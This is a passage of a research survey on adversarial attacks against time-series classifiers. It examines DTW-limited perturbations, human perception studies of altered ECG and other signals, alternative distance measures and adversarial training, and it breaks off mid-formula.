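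Gu and colleagues come closer to a fair comparison. They ran seven attacks with the same nominal budget of 0.25 on three datasets and three classifiers, and measured both Euclidean and DTW distance. Their own attack, SFAttack, concentrates its change on the stretch of the signal that best distinguishes the classes. The results for heartbeats and one convolutional classifier are typical:

| Attack | Success | Euclidean distance | DTW |
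|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.23% | 15.82 | 215.74 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 81.76% | 15.67 | 201.47 |
| PGD | 84.63% | 13.28 | 194.32 |
| SFAttack | 83.47% | 10.34 | 150.50 |

SFAttack's success rate is about one percentage point lower than PGD's, and its changes are 22% smaller in Euclidean distance and 23% smaller in DTW distance. On a second classifier, altering a random stretch of the signal instead of a distinctive one of the same length raised the DTW distance from 167.42 to 204.32 and left the success rate almost unchanged. The part of the signal an attacker alters can therefore greatly affect the size of the change, even without any warping.

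We should treat these distances with caution because they don't fit the stated budget of 0.25. If the budget limits the Euclidean distance, none of them could exceed 0.25. If it limits the change to each sample, a distance of 15.82 would require more than 4,000 samples, but an ECG200 heartbeat has 96. The reported values may be sums over several signals. They can still rank the attacks if they all use the same scale, but we can't compare them with distances from other papers.

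### What a proper trade-off curve would show

An attack's success rate depends on how much the attacker is willing to alter the signal, so researchers usually plot it against the size of the change. For each signal that the network classifies correctly, they find the smallest distance at which the attack succeeds. The height of the curve at $\delta$ is the share of these signals whose smallest distance is at most $\delta$. Suppose an attack needs DTW distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 on three signals and never succeeds on a fourth. Its curve rises to 25% at 0.2, 50% at 0.5 and 75% at 0.9, and stays there.

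A fair test of DTW-AR would plot its success rate against exact DTW distance, alongside the curves for PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack on the same signals, network and targets. It would state the window and the square-root convention, then repeat the plot with Euclidean distance. If DTW-AR's curve were higher than the others on the DTW plot but lower on the Euclidean one, the attack would be finding the delayed and stretched signals that motivate the method. If its curve were lower on both, its high success rates would come from larger changes.

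Even the DTW plot would favour a DTW attack somewhat, because its permitted set is usually larger at the same $\delta$. A third plot could avoid this by replacing the distance with the share of viewers who notice the change or would now label the signal differently.

None of the attack papers discussed here makes this comparison. Gu and colleagues vary the budget of their own attack on one classifier and find that success levels off at around 0.25. Wang and colleagues vary $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 1 for FGSM, PGD and Auto-Attack on ECG200, and plot success and size separately. Neither study includes an attack with a DTW limit.

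Belkhouja and colleagues have released the code for DTW-AR, and Wang and colleagues have released their trained networks and altered signals. For a comparison, someone could run DTW-AR on those networks and compute both distances for every result without designing a new attack.

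## What do human studies show about which changes people notice?

People spot jagged changes to a heart trace far more often than smooth ones. When they compare different recordings on a line chart, their judgments of which look alike tend to match DTW more closely than Euclidean distance. No experiment described here tests whether people overlook changes with a small DTW distance, so these findings don't establish that they do.

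### What a direct test would need

A direct test would show people an original signal beside an altered copy and ask which is the altered one. The experimenter would vary the size of the change, as measured by both DTW and Euclidean distance, and record how often viewers chose correctly.

To test whether DTW or Euclidean distance better predicts what people notice, a study needs pairs of changes whose relative sizes differ between the two measures. For example, it could compare delaying a long sine wave by a tenth of a period with adding noise of the same Euclidean size. The delay has a much smaller DTW distance, so if viewers noticed the noise more often, DTW would be the better guide for that pair.

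A second comparison would hold the DTW distance fixed. Adding a bump of height 1 to the six-sample series gives a DTW distance of 1, and so does adding the same bump and delaying the spike by one step. If DTW tracked what people notice, they would notice the two changes equally often.

Guessing gives 50% correct answers in such a test, so the raw score overstates how often people see the change. If a viewer spots the change in a share $p$ of the pairs and guesses on the rest, the expected score is $(1+p)/2$.

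Belkhouja and colleagues report no test of this kind for DTW-AR. The studies below each answer part of the question, or a neighbouring one.

### Clinicians and altered heart traces

Han and colleagues come closest to measuring detection. Their clinicians scored 95% on the PGD versions and 62% on the smoothed ones. By the formula above, these scores correspond to really spotting the change in 90% of the PGD pairs and 24% of the smoothed pairs.

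People could probably still notice some of the smoothed changes. If one person had judged 100 smoothed pairs, they would have gotten 62 or more right by guessing only about 1% of the time. The gap between the two attacks' detection rates shows that the shape of a change strongly affects whether people notice it, but two rates aren't enough to show how detection increases with DTW or Euclidean distance.

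Chen and colleagues took 12 recordings from the same public collection, the 2017 PhysioNet challenge, and made three altered versions of each: one with a Euclidean penalty, one with their smoothness penalty, and one with both. They then asked three cardiologists to classify all 48 traces, in random order, as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, another abnormal rhythm or noise.

All three cardiologists gave every altered trace the same label as its original, for 108 matching judgements out of 108. The only disagreement with the dataset's labels was on an original trace, where one cardiologist classified atrial fibrillation as another abnormal rhythm.

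This is good evidence that the changes preserved the label, but it doesn't show that they were imperceptible. The cardiologists saw at least some of them and thought the instrument might have caused them. Chen and colleagues suggest that the diagnosis stayed the same because most of the changes fell in the valleys of the wave, while the cardiologists judged the rhythm from the intervals between peaks.

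The result doesn't show which of the three penalties preserves the diagnosis best, because all of them scored 100%. Even the Euclidean versions kept their diagnosis, despite their runs of small peaks. The sample of 12 originals is also small. If an attack changed the apparent diagnosis of 22% of traces, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no such case among 12.

All three penalties heavily penalize moving a tall peak, so these attacks had little scope to change the intervals that the cardiologists relied on. An attack limited by DTW can move a peak while adding little to the DTW distance. Doctors who dismissed a ripple in a valley as instrument noise might react quite differently to a beat that arrives early.

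### Which altered trace looks closer to the original?

Chen and colleagues also recruited 57 people without medical training through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In each task, participants saw an original trace and two altered versions made with different penalties, and chose the version that looked closer to the original. Five people judged each set of traces, which gave 9,000 choices.

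The 81% preference for smooth versions mentioned earlier is a share of majority decisions, so it doesn't show how much the people in each group of five disagreed. Because the published results separate the sets won by four or five votes from those won by three, we can calculate upper and lower bounds on the share of individual votes that went to smooth versions.

| Comparison | Sets won by the first version | Individual votes for the first version (calculated) |
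|---|---|---|
| Smoothness against Euclidean | 81% | 64–78% |
| Both penalties against Euclidean | 84% | 67–81% |
| Smoothness against both penalties | 60% | 52–61% |

The preference for smooth changes over Euclidean ones is still clear. Participants only had to say which version was closer to the original, but if both had looked identical to it, they would have had to guess, and the votes would have split about evenly. So in many of the sets, at least one altered version must have looked different from the original. It is unknown which one did, or whether anyone would have noticed the difference without being told to compare.

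Chen and colleagues first considered DTW as their penalty because earlier experiments had found that it ranks curves more like people do. They left its smooth version, Soft-DTW, out of this human study because it required too much computation. A 30-second trace has 9,000 samples, so the alignment table has 81 million cells, and each iteration of the attack took 12.28 seconds, compared with 0.05 seconds for the other penalties.

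Chen and colleagues needed 600 examples per penalty, each taking hundreds of iterations. At 300 iterations per example, that comes to about 26 days of processor time, while a smaller study with 50 examples would have needed about two days. They argue that omitting the DTW penalty doesn't affect their main conclusions, since their other attacks already succeeded almost every time. That is reasonable for a paper about fooling a classifier, but it means that viewers never compared a DTW penalty with a Euclidean one.

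In the one example plotted, Soft-DTW left less severe spikes than the Euclidean penalty did, but more severe spikes than the combination of smoothness and Euclidean distance did. One example is not enough to rank the three.

### Does an altered signal still resemble its class?

The human studies of TSFool concern the Camouflage Coefficient, which is below 1 when an altered signal is relatively closer to the average of its own class than to the wrong class's average. To test whether the coefficient agrees with what people see, Wang and colleagues showed plots of ECG200 heartbeats to 65 volunteers, 29 men and 36 women aged 18 to 60.

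Both studies had seven questions. In the first, volunteers saw the same TSFool signal drawn among signals of its own class and among signals of the class the network had wrongly chosen, and said which group it fitted better. In the second, they saw two altered versions of the same heartbeat, one by TSFool and one by PGD, each drawn among signals of the original class, and chose the one that fitted better. The volunteers didn't know which option was which. The remaining votes in each row were neutral.

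| Question | Study 1: own class | Study 1: wrong class | Study 2: TSFool | Study 2: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 41 | 54 | 10 |
| 2 | 13 | 48 | 58 | 5 |
| 3 | 55 | 4 | 51 | 12 |
| 4 | 37 | 22 | 57 | 6 |
| 5 | 47 | 13 | 58 | 4 |
| 6 | 55 | 8 | 60 | 3 |
| 7 | 31 | 28 | 58 | 5 |
| All | 258 | 164 | 396 | 45 |

The first study gives the coefficient only weak support. Most volunteers chose the correct class for five of the seven signals, but coin flips would do at least that well 23% of the time, and the margin for the seventh signal was only three votes. For the first two signals, a clear majority chose the wrong class, agreeing with the network's supposed mistake.

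TSFool's signals on ECG200 have an average coefficient of 0.63, so people should see them as members of their own class. Wang and colleagues don't give the coefficients for individual questions, so we can't check whether the two failures had higher ones than the rest.

In the second study, TSFool received 87% of all votes and won all seven questions. PGD's signals have a higher average coefficient, which is consistent with the votes. But PGD's changes are also about twice as large, and Wang and colleagues describe the distortion in their PGD example as obvious. The volunteers may have preferred TSFool simply because its changes were smaller and less jagged.

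Carlini and Wagner's attack, which was included in the same experiments, would have been a better comparison for TSFool. On ECG200, its changes are the same average size as TSFool's, but its coefficient is much higher. If volunteers had preferred TSFool to that attack, the size of the changes could not easily have explained the result.

Neither study is about DTW, since the coefficient uses ordinary norms and TSFool doesn't warp the signals. The volunteers judged how well signals resembled a class, and nobody asked them whether a signal looked altered. A heartbeat with an odd notch might fit its class well and still make a viewer suspicious.

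### Do people rank similarity as DTW does?

The evidence that connects DTW with human judgement comes from research on searching and plotting data, where nobody is trying to fool a classifier.

Eichmann and Zgraggen, in *Evaluating Subjective Accuracy in Time Series Pattern-Matching Using Human-Annotated Rankings* (2015), studied a program that lets people sketch a curve and search for similar stretches of data. Six graduate students drew 112 sketches of patterns in crime reports, share prices, basketball scores and temperatures. For eight of these sketches, crowd workers narrowed 100 candidate stretches down to the 15 most similar. For every possible pair of these 15, nine workers then chose the stretch that looked more like the sketch.

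The votes gave a human ranking for each sketch, which Eichmann and Zgraggen compared with the rankings produced by several distance measures. They used Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 when two rankings are identical:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $i$ and $n$ is the number of items. DTW came closest to the human rankings overall, while Euclidean distance did worse or equally well.

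For one sketch, DTW scored 0.9 and Euclidean distance 0.775. With 15 items, these scores correspond to typical (root mean square) errors of about 1.9 and 2.9 places in the ranking. Euclidean distance is less accurate here but still useful.

Some of DTW's advantage may also come from the sketches. A pen stroke has unevenly spaced points, so the program has to convert it into a regular series, and some conversion methods badly distorted the short sketches. Eichmann and Zgraggen found that DTW could partly make up for this distortion, while Euclidean distance sometimes did very badly. Adversarial signals don't have this distortion to correct. Eichmann and Zgraggen describe their evidence that human and computed rankings can differ drastically as anecdotal, and say that understanding the measures better requires rigorous statistical analysis.

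Gogolou, Tsandilas and colleagues used real recordings of brain activity in *Comparing Similarity Perception in Time Series Visualizations* (2018). Eighteen people saw a short recording of an abnormal discharge and chose the most similar of four other recordings. The four included the best match under DTW and the best match under Euclidean distance. The other two ranked between 20th and 30th by one measure or the other. The DTW warping window was 10% of the recording's length.

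On line charts, participants chose the best DTW match 1.87 times as often as the best Euclidean match, averaged over participants. Counting only these two options, the DTW match received roughly 65% of the choices. Participants chose one of the poorer matches about a third of the time, so both measures often failed to predict the choice.

The queries were also unusual. Gogolou and colleagues started with 202 and kept only the 30 for which the top five matches under each measure were missing from the other measure's top ten. This is a sensible way to contrast two measures, but they would agree more often on a typical recording, so DTW's advantage would be smaller.

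### How the chart changes the answer

Gogolou and colleagues repeated the choice task with colourfields and horizon graphs. A colourfield is a strip that shows the value at each moment by colour alone. A horizon graph cuts the vertical range into bands, gives each a different colour and overlays them to save space.

A second experiment, with 18 other people, compared plain Euclidean matches with matches found after z-normalisation, which removes differences in level and height. In both columns below, each ratio is the number of times people chose the more tolerant measure's best match for every time they chose the plain Euclidean one.

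| Chart | DTW against Euclidean | Normalised against plain Euclidean | Agreement in the DTW experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line chart | 1.87 | 1.33 | 0.44 |
| Horizon graph | 2.64 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Colourfield | 1.23 | 1.55 | 0.26 |

The agreement score is 0 if participants agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. With horizon graphs, participants showed the strongest preference for DTW but agreed least about which series was most similar.

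The ratio for colourfields may mean very little, because averaging ratios biases the average upward. If half the participants chose the DTW match twice as often as the Euclidean match and the other half did the reverse, the average would be 1.25. The 1.33 and 1.55 in the second experiment are also uncertain because participants differed widely.

People's judgments probably differ between charts because each chart draws attention to different features. In a colourfield, stretching a spike widens a coloured stripe, which is easy to see. For one query, only four of 12 people chose the DTW match on the colourfield, compared with eight or nine on the other two charts. On a horizon graph, a slight change in level can push a value into another band and change its colour. People using horizon graphs tolerated warping but not vertical shifts.

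The colour scale may also have some influence. In a follow-up experiment with a scale designed to make equal steps in value look equally large, the differences between the measures were smaller, although the results for the two scales did not differ significantly.

This fits with the test by Chen and colleagues, in which small changes in value stood out more in a line curve than in a grey-scale image. An attacker's warping may be easier to notice in a colourfield, while small added bumps may be easier to notice in a line chart. Anyone who claims that a change is imperceptible should therefore specify the type of chart. Clinicians who read line traces and engineers who scan coloured strips could disagree about whether a change to the same signal is noticeable.

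### Judging two series similar is not failing to notice a change

A person asked to pick the most similar of four recordings usually sees differences in all of them and has to decide which matter least. For example, a viewer may choose a stretched spike as the best match and still see immediately that it is wider. Someone looking for tampering, by contrast, counts any unexplained difference as evidence.

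The layout of the brain-recording experiment also made delays harder to see. Gogolou and colleagues shifted the series sideways by random amounts because point-by-point comparison would have put DTW at a disadvantage. This suits the work of their neuroscientists, who compare events that occur at different times. But a person checking an altered signal against the original would probably line the two up, which would make a delay obvious.

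These experiments also tested larger differences than adversarial attacks produce, because the candidates were separate recordings or separate stretches of data, while an adversarial signal is a slightly altered copy. People may judge which of several recordings looks closest by overall shape, but may notice an altered copy because of one small notch. Good agreement between DTW and human judgments of separate recordings therefore doesn't guarantee good agreement for altered copies.

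A 2016 experiment by Correll and Gleicher is closer in this respect, because they deformed the query itself. As Gogolou and colleagues summarise it, people compared simple patterns, such as lines and sine waves, with transformed versions of them. Most transformations did not lower the similarity ratings, and no single algorithm matched the human judgements. However, a high similarity rating doesn't mean that the participants missed the transformation.

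*Ranking Time Series using a Time Warping Ideal Point Model* (2026) proposes asking experts to compare two time series, because they often disagree when they label series one at a time, especially in medicine, and comparisons are easier and more consistent. It models the answers with DTW or a related measure. Consistent answers would also help in a detection test, provided that people were asked which signal had been altered.

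The task used by Gogolou and colleagues would need only a small change to test which alterations people notice. Instead of four different recordings, participants could see four copies of the query, one of them altered, and pick the odd one out. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time. Running the test with the copies lined up and again with them shifted sideways would also show how much of people's tolerance for delays depends on the layout.

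## When does DTW itself misjudge a change?

DTW misjudges a change in timing when the correct label depends on timing. A retimed signal can be very close to the original in DTW distance even if the new timing changes the diagnosis, the handwritten digit or the day of the week. Belkhouja and colleagues acknowledge in their definition of an adversarial example that the task determines which changes should make no difference. But they use DTW on every dataset without asking whether its tolerance for changes in timing suits the task.

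### Heartbeats, pen strokes and rush hours

Atrial fibrillation is a heart rhythm disorder whose main signs include irregular intervals between beats. The cardiologists in Chen and colleagues' study judged the rhythm from the intervals between peaks.

Suppose a five-second trace with 128 samples per second has six identical beats, 0.8 seconds apart, on a flat line. An attacker moves each beat up to 10 samples (78 milliseconds) earlier or later. The intervals can now range from 0.64 to 0.96 seconds, so the rhythm can become irregular, but the DTW distance is zero because DTW can lengthen or shorten a flat stretch without adding to the distance. The reverse edit would hide a rhythm disorder by making the beats look regular.

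In a noisy trace, this edit produces a small but nonzero DTW distance. If each beat is one sample wide and 1 unit high, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, moving the beats alternately 10 samples late and 10 samples early adds about 0.024 to DTW's sum of squared differences. Deleting a single beat adds about 1, roughly 40 times as much, even though moving the beats changes the rhythm of the whole trace.

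The AtrialFibrillation dataset can't show how often such an edit would change a diagnosis. According to *The UEA multivariate time series classification archive, 2018*, all its recordings show atrial fibrillation, and the classes differ in whether the episode ends within a second of the recording's end, at least a minute after it, or not for at least an hour. A proper test would also need recordings of normal rhythms.

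In other tasks, the channels have to stay synchronized. PenDigits, from the same archive, contains the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a pen as people write digits. Delaying both coordinates equally preserves the digit's shape, but delaying only one distorts it. For example, when a pen draws a circle, its two coordinates rise and fall a quarter of a period apart, so delaying one of them by a quarter of a period turns the circle into a straight line.

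DTW leaves much of that delay out of the distance when each channel has its own path, but not when all channels share one. In *Benchmarking Multivariate Time Series Classification Algorithms* (Pasos Ruiz, Flynn and Bagnall, 2020), a nearest-neighbour classifier correctly classifies 97.7% of the PenDigits test set with a shared path and 93.9% with separate paths. On Handwriting, where a smartwatch's three motion channels record someone writing letters, the scores are 60.7% and 50.9%.

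Whether a shared path works better than separate ones depends on the task. Shifaz, Pelletier and colleagues (2021), in *Elastic Similarity and Distance Measures for Multivariate Time Series*, tested DTW and seven related measures on 23 datasets. On some datasets every measure worked better with a shared path, and on others every measure did better with separate paths. Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues (2026), in *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning*, also list an adaptive version that lies between the two.

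Belkhouja and colleagues report that switching to separate paths made no major difference to DTW-AR's performance. However, they measured how often the altered signals fooled networks and how well training on those signals worked, neither of which shows whether a signal still belonged to its class after its channels had drifted apart.

DTW can also understate a change when clock time matters. Each series in PEMS-SF covers one day of traffic on San Francisco Bay Area freeways, with a reading every 10 minutes from 963 sensors, and the task is to identify the day of the week. A warping window of a tenth of the series is 14 steps, or 2 hours and 20 minutes. An attacker could move the morning peak from 7:00 to 9:20 while adding little to the DTW distance, and a working day might start to look like a weekend.

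In the benchmark by Pasos Ruiz and colleagues, nearest-neighbour DTW classifies 71% to 73% of these days correctly, compared with 98% for HIVE-COTE, which combines several kinds of classifier. The gap fits the idea that DTW ignores useful timing but doesn't prove it, because a Euclidean nearest-neighbour classifier might do just as badly with so many channels.

Some datasets classed as time series are ordered by wavelength instead of time. EthanolConcentration, for example, contains light spectra of alcohol solutions in whisky bottles, sampled every half nanometre. Different ranges of wavelength carry different physical information, so warping a spectrum may change what a feature means by moving it to another wavelength. On this four-class dataset, nearest-neighbour DTW classifies only 30% to 32% of the spectra correctly, while HIVE-COTE classifies 79% correctly.

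### Is closeness in DTW a good guide to class?

Belkhouja and colleagues compared their network with classifiers that use the nearest training signals under DTW. Their accuracy figures are below, alongside Pasos Ruiz and colleagues' figures for always guessing the most common class.

| Dataset | Nearest signal | Vote of 5 nearest | Vote of 10 nearest | Network | Most common class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
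| AtrialFibrillation | 38% | 13% | 36% | 40% | 33% |
| Epilepsy | 56% | 40% | 32% | 95% | 27% |
| ERing | 85% | 86% | 75% | 94% | 17% |
| Heartbeat | 63% | 67% | 68% | 70% | 72% |
| RacketSports | 75% | 70% | 65% | 86% | 28% |

DTW trails the network on all five datasets, by far the most on Epilepsy.

Belkhouja and colleagues blame DTW's failure to obey the triangle inequality. Two signals can both be close to a third and still be far from each other, so they consider a vote among several neighbours unreliable. That can't explain the first column, which uses only one neighbour and so involves no vote. The drop on ERing with ten neighbours also has a simpler explanation. The training set has only 30 signals for six classes, an average of five per class, so most votes must include signals from other classes.

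They also suggest that DTW performs poorly on data with many channels, though their own results don't fit this idea well. DTW trails the network by 39 percentage points on Epilepsy, which has three channels, but by only 7 on Heartbeat, which has 61.

The 56% on Epilepsy is doubtful, because the benchmark by Pasos Ruiz and colleagues repeats the archive's 96% to 98%. But the benchmark and the archive share authors and a fixed split of the data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Belkhouja and colleagues used a warping window set to 10, while the benchmark used none. A narrow window makes DTW more like Euclidean distance, but even Euclidean distance gets 67% in the archive's test, so the window alone probably doesn't explain the low score.

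DTW's tolerance for differences in timing also suits the Epilepsy dataset. Healthy volunteers wore a motion sensor on the wrist while they walked, ran, sawed or mimicked a seizure. Slow and fast walking belong to the same class, so tolerating differences in tempo should help.

In the benchmark, nearest-neighbour DTW scores about 92% on a later version of ERing with 270 test signals, close to the network's 94%. This also supports the suspicion that the archive's original figure of 13.3% was an error.

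AtrialFibrillation has the opposite problem, because only one of the benchmark's 12 classifiers beats random guessing on it, with 40% accuracy. The 38% for DTW can't come from a single run on the 15 standard test recordings, since five correct answers give 33% and six give 40%. It may be an average or come from a different split.

The table is therefore weak evidence that DTW is a poor guide to class. The network still does better on RacketSports, but the gap is small because DTW reaches 80% to 84% there in the benchmark. PEMS-SF and EthanolConcentration are better evidence against DTW, although Belkhouja and colleagues didn't choose either for their main experiments.

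### Restricting how far DTW can warp

Because DTW can match one sample to a long run of samples, an attacker can turn a spike into a plateau for free.

Herrmann and Webb (2021), in *Amercing*, illustrate the problem with three series that each contain five 1s and a single −1. Compared with the first series, the −1 is shifted by one step in the second and by two steps in the third. DTW gives both a distance of zero from the first series, although one would expect the second to be closer.

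A warping window doesn't fix the ranking. With a window of two or more steps, both distances are still zero. With a window of one step, the distance is 8 for the two-step move and still zero for the one-step move. With no warping, both distances are 8. Herrmann and Webb call this a crude step function, because warping adds nothing to the distance inside the window and isn't possible beyond it.

Weighted DTW replaces the hard cutoff with a weight that grows with the time between matched samples. But the weight multiplies the difference in value, so matching two equal values adds nothing to the distance, however far apart they are in time. An attacker can therefore still move the −1 without increasing the distance.

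Derivative DTW tackles a different mistake. Ordinary DTW sometimes stretches time to explain a difference in height, or fails to pair two peaks because one is taller. As Shifaz and colleagues describe it, derivative DTW aligns the slopes of the two series instead of their values. The slope at a sample is the average of two slopes, one from the previous sample to this one and one from the previous sample to the next, which simplifies to

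$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,(x_{i+1} + 2x_i - 3x_{i-1}).$$

Derivative DTW penalizes turning a spike into a plateau, because the plateau has a flat top that the spike lacks. Holding a spike of height 3 for three steps gives a distance of about 5.1 instead of zero. But moving the spike along a flat stretch still gives a distance of zero, and adding a constant to the whole signal now does too. With derivative DTW as the perturbation budget, an attacker could therefore turn a patient's temperature record from normal to feverish.

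Herrmann and Webb's solution, amerced DTW, adds a fixed penalty $\omega$ for each step along the path that advances in only one of the two series. Moving the −1 by one time step requires one such step to leave the diagonal and another to return, so the distance is $2\omega$. Moving it by two time steps gives a distance of $4\omega$, or 8 if that is less, since the path can always stay on the diagonal.

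For a path with $P$ index pairs between series of length $T$, the penalties add up to $2\omega(P-T)$. *Parameterizing the cost function of Dynamic Time Warping* (2023) has $P-T+1$ in place of $P-T$, but if $P$ counts index pairs, that would penalize the diagonal path, which has no warping.

Amerced DTW also distinguishes a late recording from an irregular one. In the heart trace with six beats, if every beat comes 10 samples late, the path takes 10 steps off the diagonal and 10 back, for a penalty of $20\omega$. Moving the beats alternately 10 samples late and 10 early gives a penalty of $120\omega$, because the path has to cross the diagonal between beats. A window of 10 allows both edits without penalty, although only the second disturbs the rhythm.

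The penalty $\omega$ is hard to choose. *Proximity Forest 2.0* (2023) notes that a penalty that is small for one dataset may be huge for another, because its effect depends on the size of the differences in value. Herrmann and Webb set the largest penalty to the average squared Euclidean distance between random pairs of training series. They then try 100 penalties up to that size, most of them small, and keep the one that classifies the training data best.

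*Proximity Forest 2.0* reports that amerced DTW is significantly more accurate than windowed DTW for classification on 112 datasets from the UCR archive. But the penalty that best separates the classes may not reflect which changes a viewer would notice or a doctor would accept. Herrmann and Webb say that the penalty should ideally be set using expert knowledge, and they leave uses other than classification to future work.

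They also prove that amerced DTW always lies between DTW and squared Euclidean distance. A limit on amerced DTW therefore still allows every change that the same limit on squared Euclidean distance would allow, including the bump on a flat stretch.

Move-split-merge, one of the measures that Shifaz and colleagues extend to several channels, also penalizes warping by adding a fixed amount to the distance for copying a sample or merging two equal ones. For single-channel series, it also obeys the triangle inequality, so two successive edits of size 1 cannot take a signal further than 2 from the original.

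### Limits on statistics, smoothness and timestamps

Some limits on adversarial changes don't use alignment. *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features* (2022), by Belkhouja and Doppa, presents TSA-STAT, an attack that limits how much the signal's statistical features can change. It creates adversarial examples with polynomial transformations instead of just adding a perturbation.

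The choice of features determines which changes such a limit catches. Limits on the mean and standard deviation, for example, would catch a raised baseline or strong added noise but miss any reordering of the samples, because neither statistic depends on their order. An attacker could reverse a heartbeat recording without changing either one. Protecting a rhythm would require features that describe the order of events.

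The smoothness penalty of Chen and colleagues detects jitter and moved peaks but not a raised baseline, and it barely increases when a slow wave is delayed.

Separate budgets for timing and amplitude would make the choices explicit. Windowed DTW comes close, because the window $w$ limits how far samples move and $\delta$ limits the differences that remain after alignment. Amerced DTW combines both in one budget, so an attacker who leaves the timing alone can use the whole budget to add a bump in amplitude. For heart rhythms, adding a limit on how much the interval between beats may change would be more useful than tightening the window, because a tighter window would also rule out a harmless delay of the whole trace.

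Shifaz and colleagues describe an older measure that limits differences in value and time separately, a version of the longest common subsequence by Vlachos and colleagues. Two samples match only if they differ by less than a threshold in every channel and lie within a set number of time steps of each other. The distance is the share of samples without a match. This makes the measure robust to outliers, which is useful for noisy data but risky when setting a perturbation budget. In a signal of 100 samples, one false spike adds 0.01 to the distance no matter how tall it is.

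Forecasting adds a constraint that none of these measures covers. When a forecaster takes the last 96 readings as input, most readings appear in 96 different input windows. The usual attacks compute a separate gradient for each window, so they may raise a reading in one window and lower the same reading in the next. A single edit to the stored data can't produce both changes. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* therefore requires one change per timestamp, and its attack combines the gradients from all the windows that contain that timestamp.

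The same paper reviews earlier forecasting attacks that restricted each window in other ways. One altered only the most important time steps, and another used cosine similarity to keep the altered window close to the original. Neither restriction prevents contradictions between windows. Doubling every value also leaves cosine similarity at its maximum, although the attack that uses it limits the size of the change separately.

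The shared-change rule catches these contradictions, while a per-sample limit determines whether the change is noticeable. The rule would also matter for a DTW attack, because if each window has its own DTW budget, the same peak can arrive two steps late in one window and three steps late in the next. Measuring DTW on the whole record would prevent this. With live data, an attacker could delay a peak by holding readings back, but would have to predict the peak to make it arrive early.

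### Five changes under eight measures

To compare the measures, take a series of 100 zeros and replace one in the middle with a spike of height 3. Then make one of five changes:

- **Delay:** move the spike two steps later.
- **Stretch:** hold the spike for three steps, centred on its original position.
- **Extra spike:** add a second spike of height 1, far from the original.
- **Jitter:** alternately raise and lower samples by 0.1, raising the original spike.
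- **Offset:** raise every sample by 0.1.

The units differ between rows, so the numbers are only comparable within a row.

| Measure | Delay | Stretch | Extra spike | Jitter | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean distance | 18 | 18 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DTW, no window | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DTW, window of 1 | 18 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Derivative DTW | 0 | 5.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Amerced DTW, $\omega = 0.1$ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
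| Longest common subsequence (within 0.2 and 2 steps) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Smoothness of the change | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Change in mean / standard deviation | 0 / 0 | 0.06 / 0.21 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0 / 0.03 | 0.10 / 0 |

Amerced DTW is the only measure here that assigns a nonzero distance to both changes in timing but still ranks them below the extra spike. This result depends on the penalty $\omega$. At $\omega = 0.25$ the delay has the same distance as the extra spike, and at 4.5 or more its distance is 18, as under squared Euclidean distance. The subsequence measure and the mean are unaffected by the jitter, and under none of the other measures do the distances for the jitter and the extra spike differ by much more than a factor of two.

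## Can a model be protected against DTW-limited changes?

Existing methods protect a model only partly against DTW-limited changes. Training on DTW-AR examples makes a network much better at classifying other DTW-AR examples, but the published tests don't run a new attack against the retrained network. Anomaly detectors can also have a certificate, a proof that no change within a certain DTW distance can alter the decision. The distances it covers are small, and the published formula overstates them.

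### Training on DTW-AR examples

Belkhouja and colleagues adversarially trained a network with DTW-AR examples and compared it with the one they had trained on randomly resampled signals. The table shows accuracy on clean signals and on DTW-AR examples.

| Dataset | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, DTW-AR training | DTW-AR examples, resampling training | DTW-AR examples, DTW-AR training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
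| AtrialFibrillation | 40% | 42% | 29% | 82% |
| Epilepsy | 95% | 98% | 26% | 96% |
| ERing | 94% | 96% | 43% | 99% |
| Heartbeat | 70% | 75% | 20% | 96% |
| RacketSports | 86% | 86% | 52% | 92% |

Clean accuracy didn't fall on any of the five datasets, whereas each of the Euclidean training methods lowered it on at least one. This is some evidence that DTW-AR examples usually keep their class, since training on many wrong labels should lower accuracy. The gain on Heartbeat is less impressive than it looks, because always guessing the most common class gives 72% accuracy.

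On four of the five datasets, the retrained network classifies attacked signals (last column) more accurately than clean ones, and on AtrialFibrillation almost twice as accurately. This is odd because an attack is supposed to make signals harder to classify.

The likely explanation is that the attack leaks the label. Heartbeat has two classes, so DTW-AR pushes every signal towards the class it doesn't belong to. A network that learns to recognise the push can identify the true class without using the heartbeat itself. With more classes, the push still rules out the class it points towards. Belkhouja and colleagues had kept the FGSM and PGD changes small partly to avoid this.

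The measured protection also depends on which network the attacker had access to. In their main robustness tests, Belkhouja and colleagues used examples that had fooled the network before retraining, and these came from the same family of attacks the retrained network had trained on. A real attacker with white-box access would run DTW-AR again on the retrained network's gradients, and the 96% on Epilepsy could drop a lot. I would treat these figures as an upper limit on the protection.

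The mix of training examples also affects robustness. Belkhouja and colleagues varied the weight $\alpha_2$, which rewards Euclidean distance from the original, between 0 and 1. Networks trained only with $\alpha_2 = 0$ resisted the Euclidean attacks but not all DTW-AR attacks. Networks trained only with non-zero values did worst, because their training included no examples close to the original in Euclidean distance.

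### Training against all alignments at once

In a second method, RO-TS, the attack changes along with the network. Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain*, set up training as a contest:

$$\min_w \max_{a} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[\ell(f(x_i + a_i, w), y_i) - \lambda\, D(x_i, x_i + a_i)\Big].$$

The attacker picks a change $a_i$ for each training signal to raise the network's loss $\ell$, with a penalty for moving far from the original. Training then adjusts the network's weights $w$ to lower the loss. As in DTW-AR, the distance is penalized but has no hard limit.

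The distance $D$ comes from the global alignment kernel, a measure of similarity that adds up a contribution from every alignment path:

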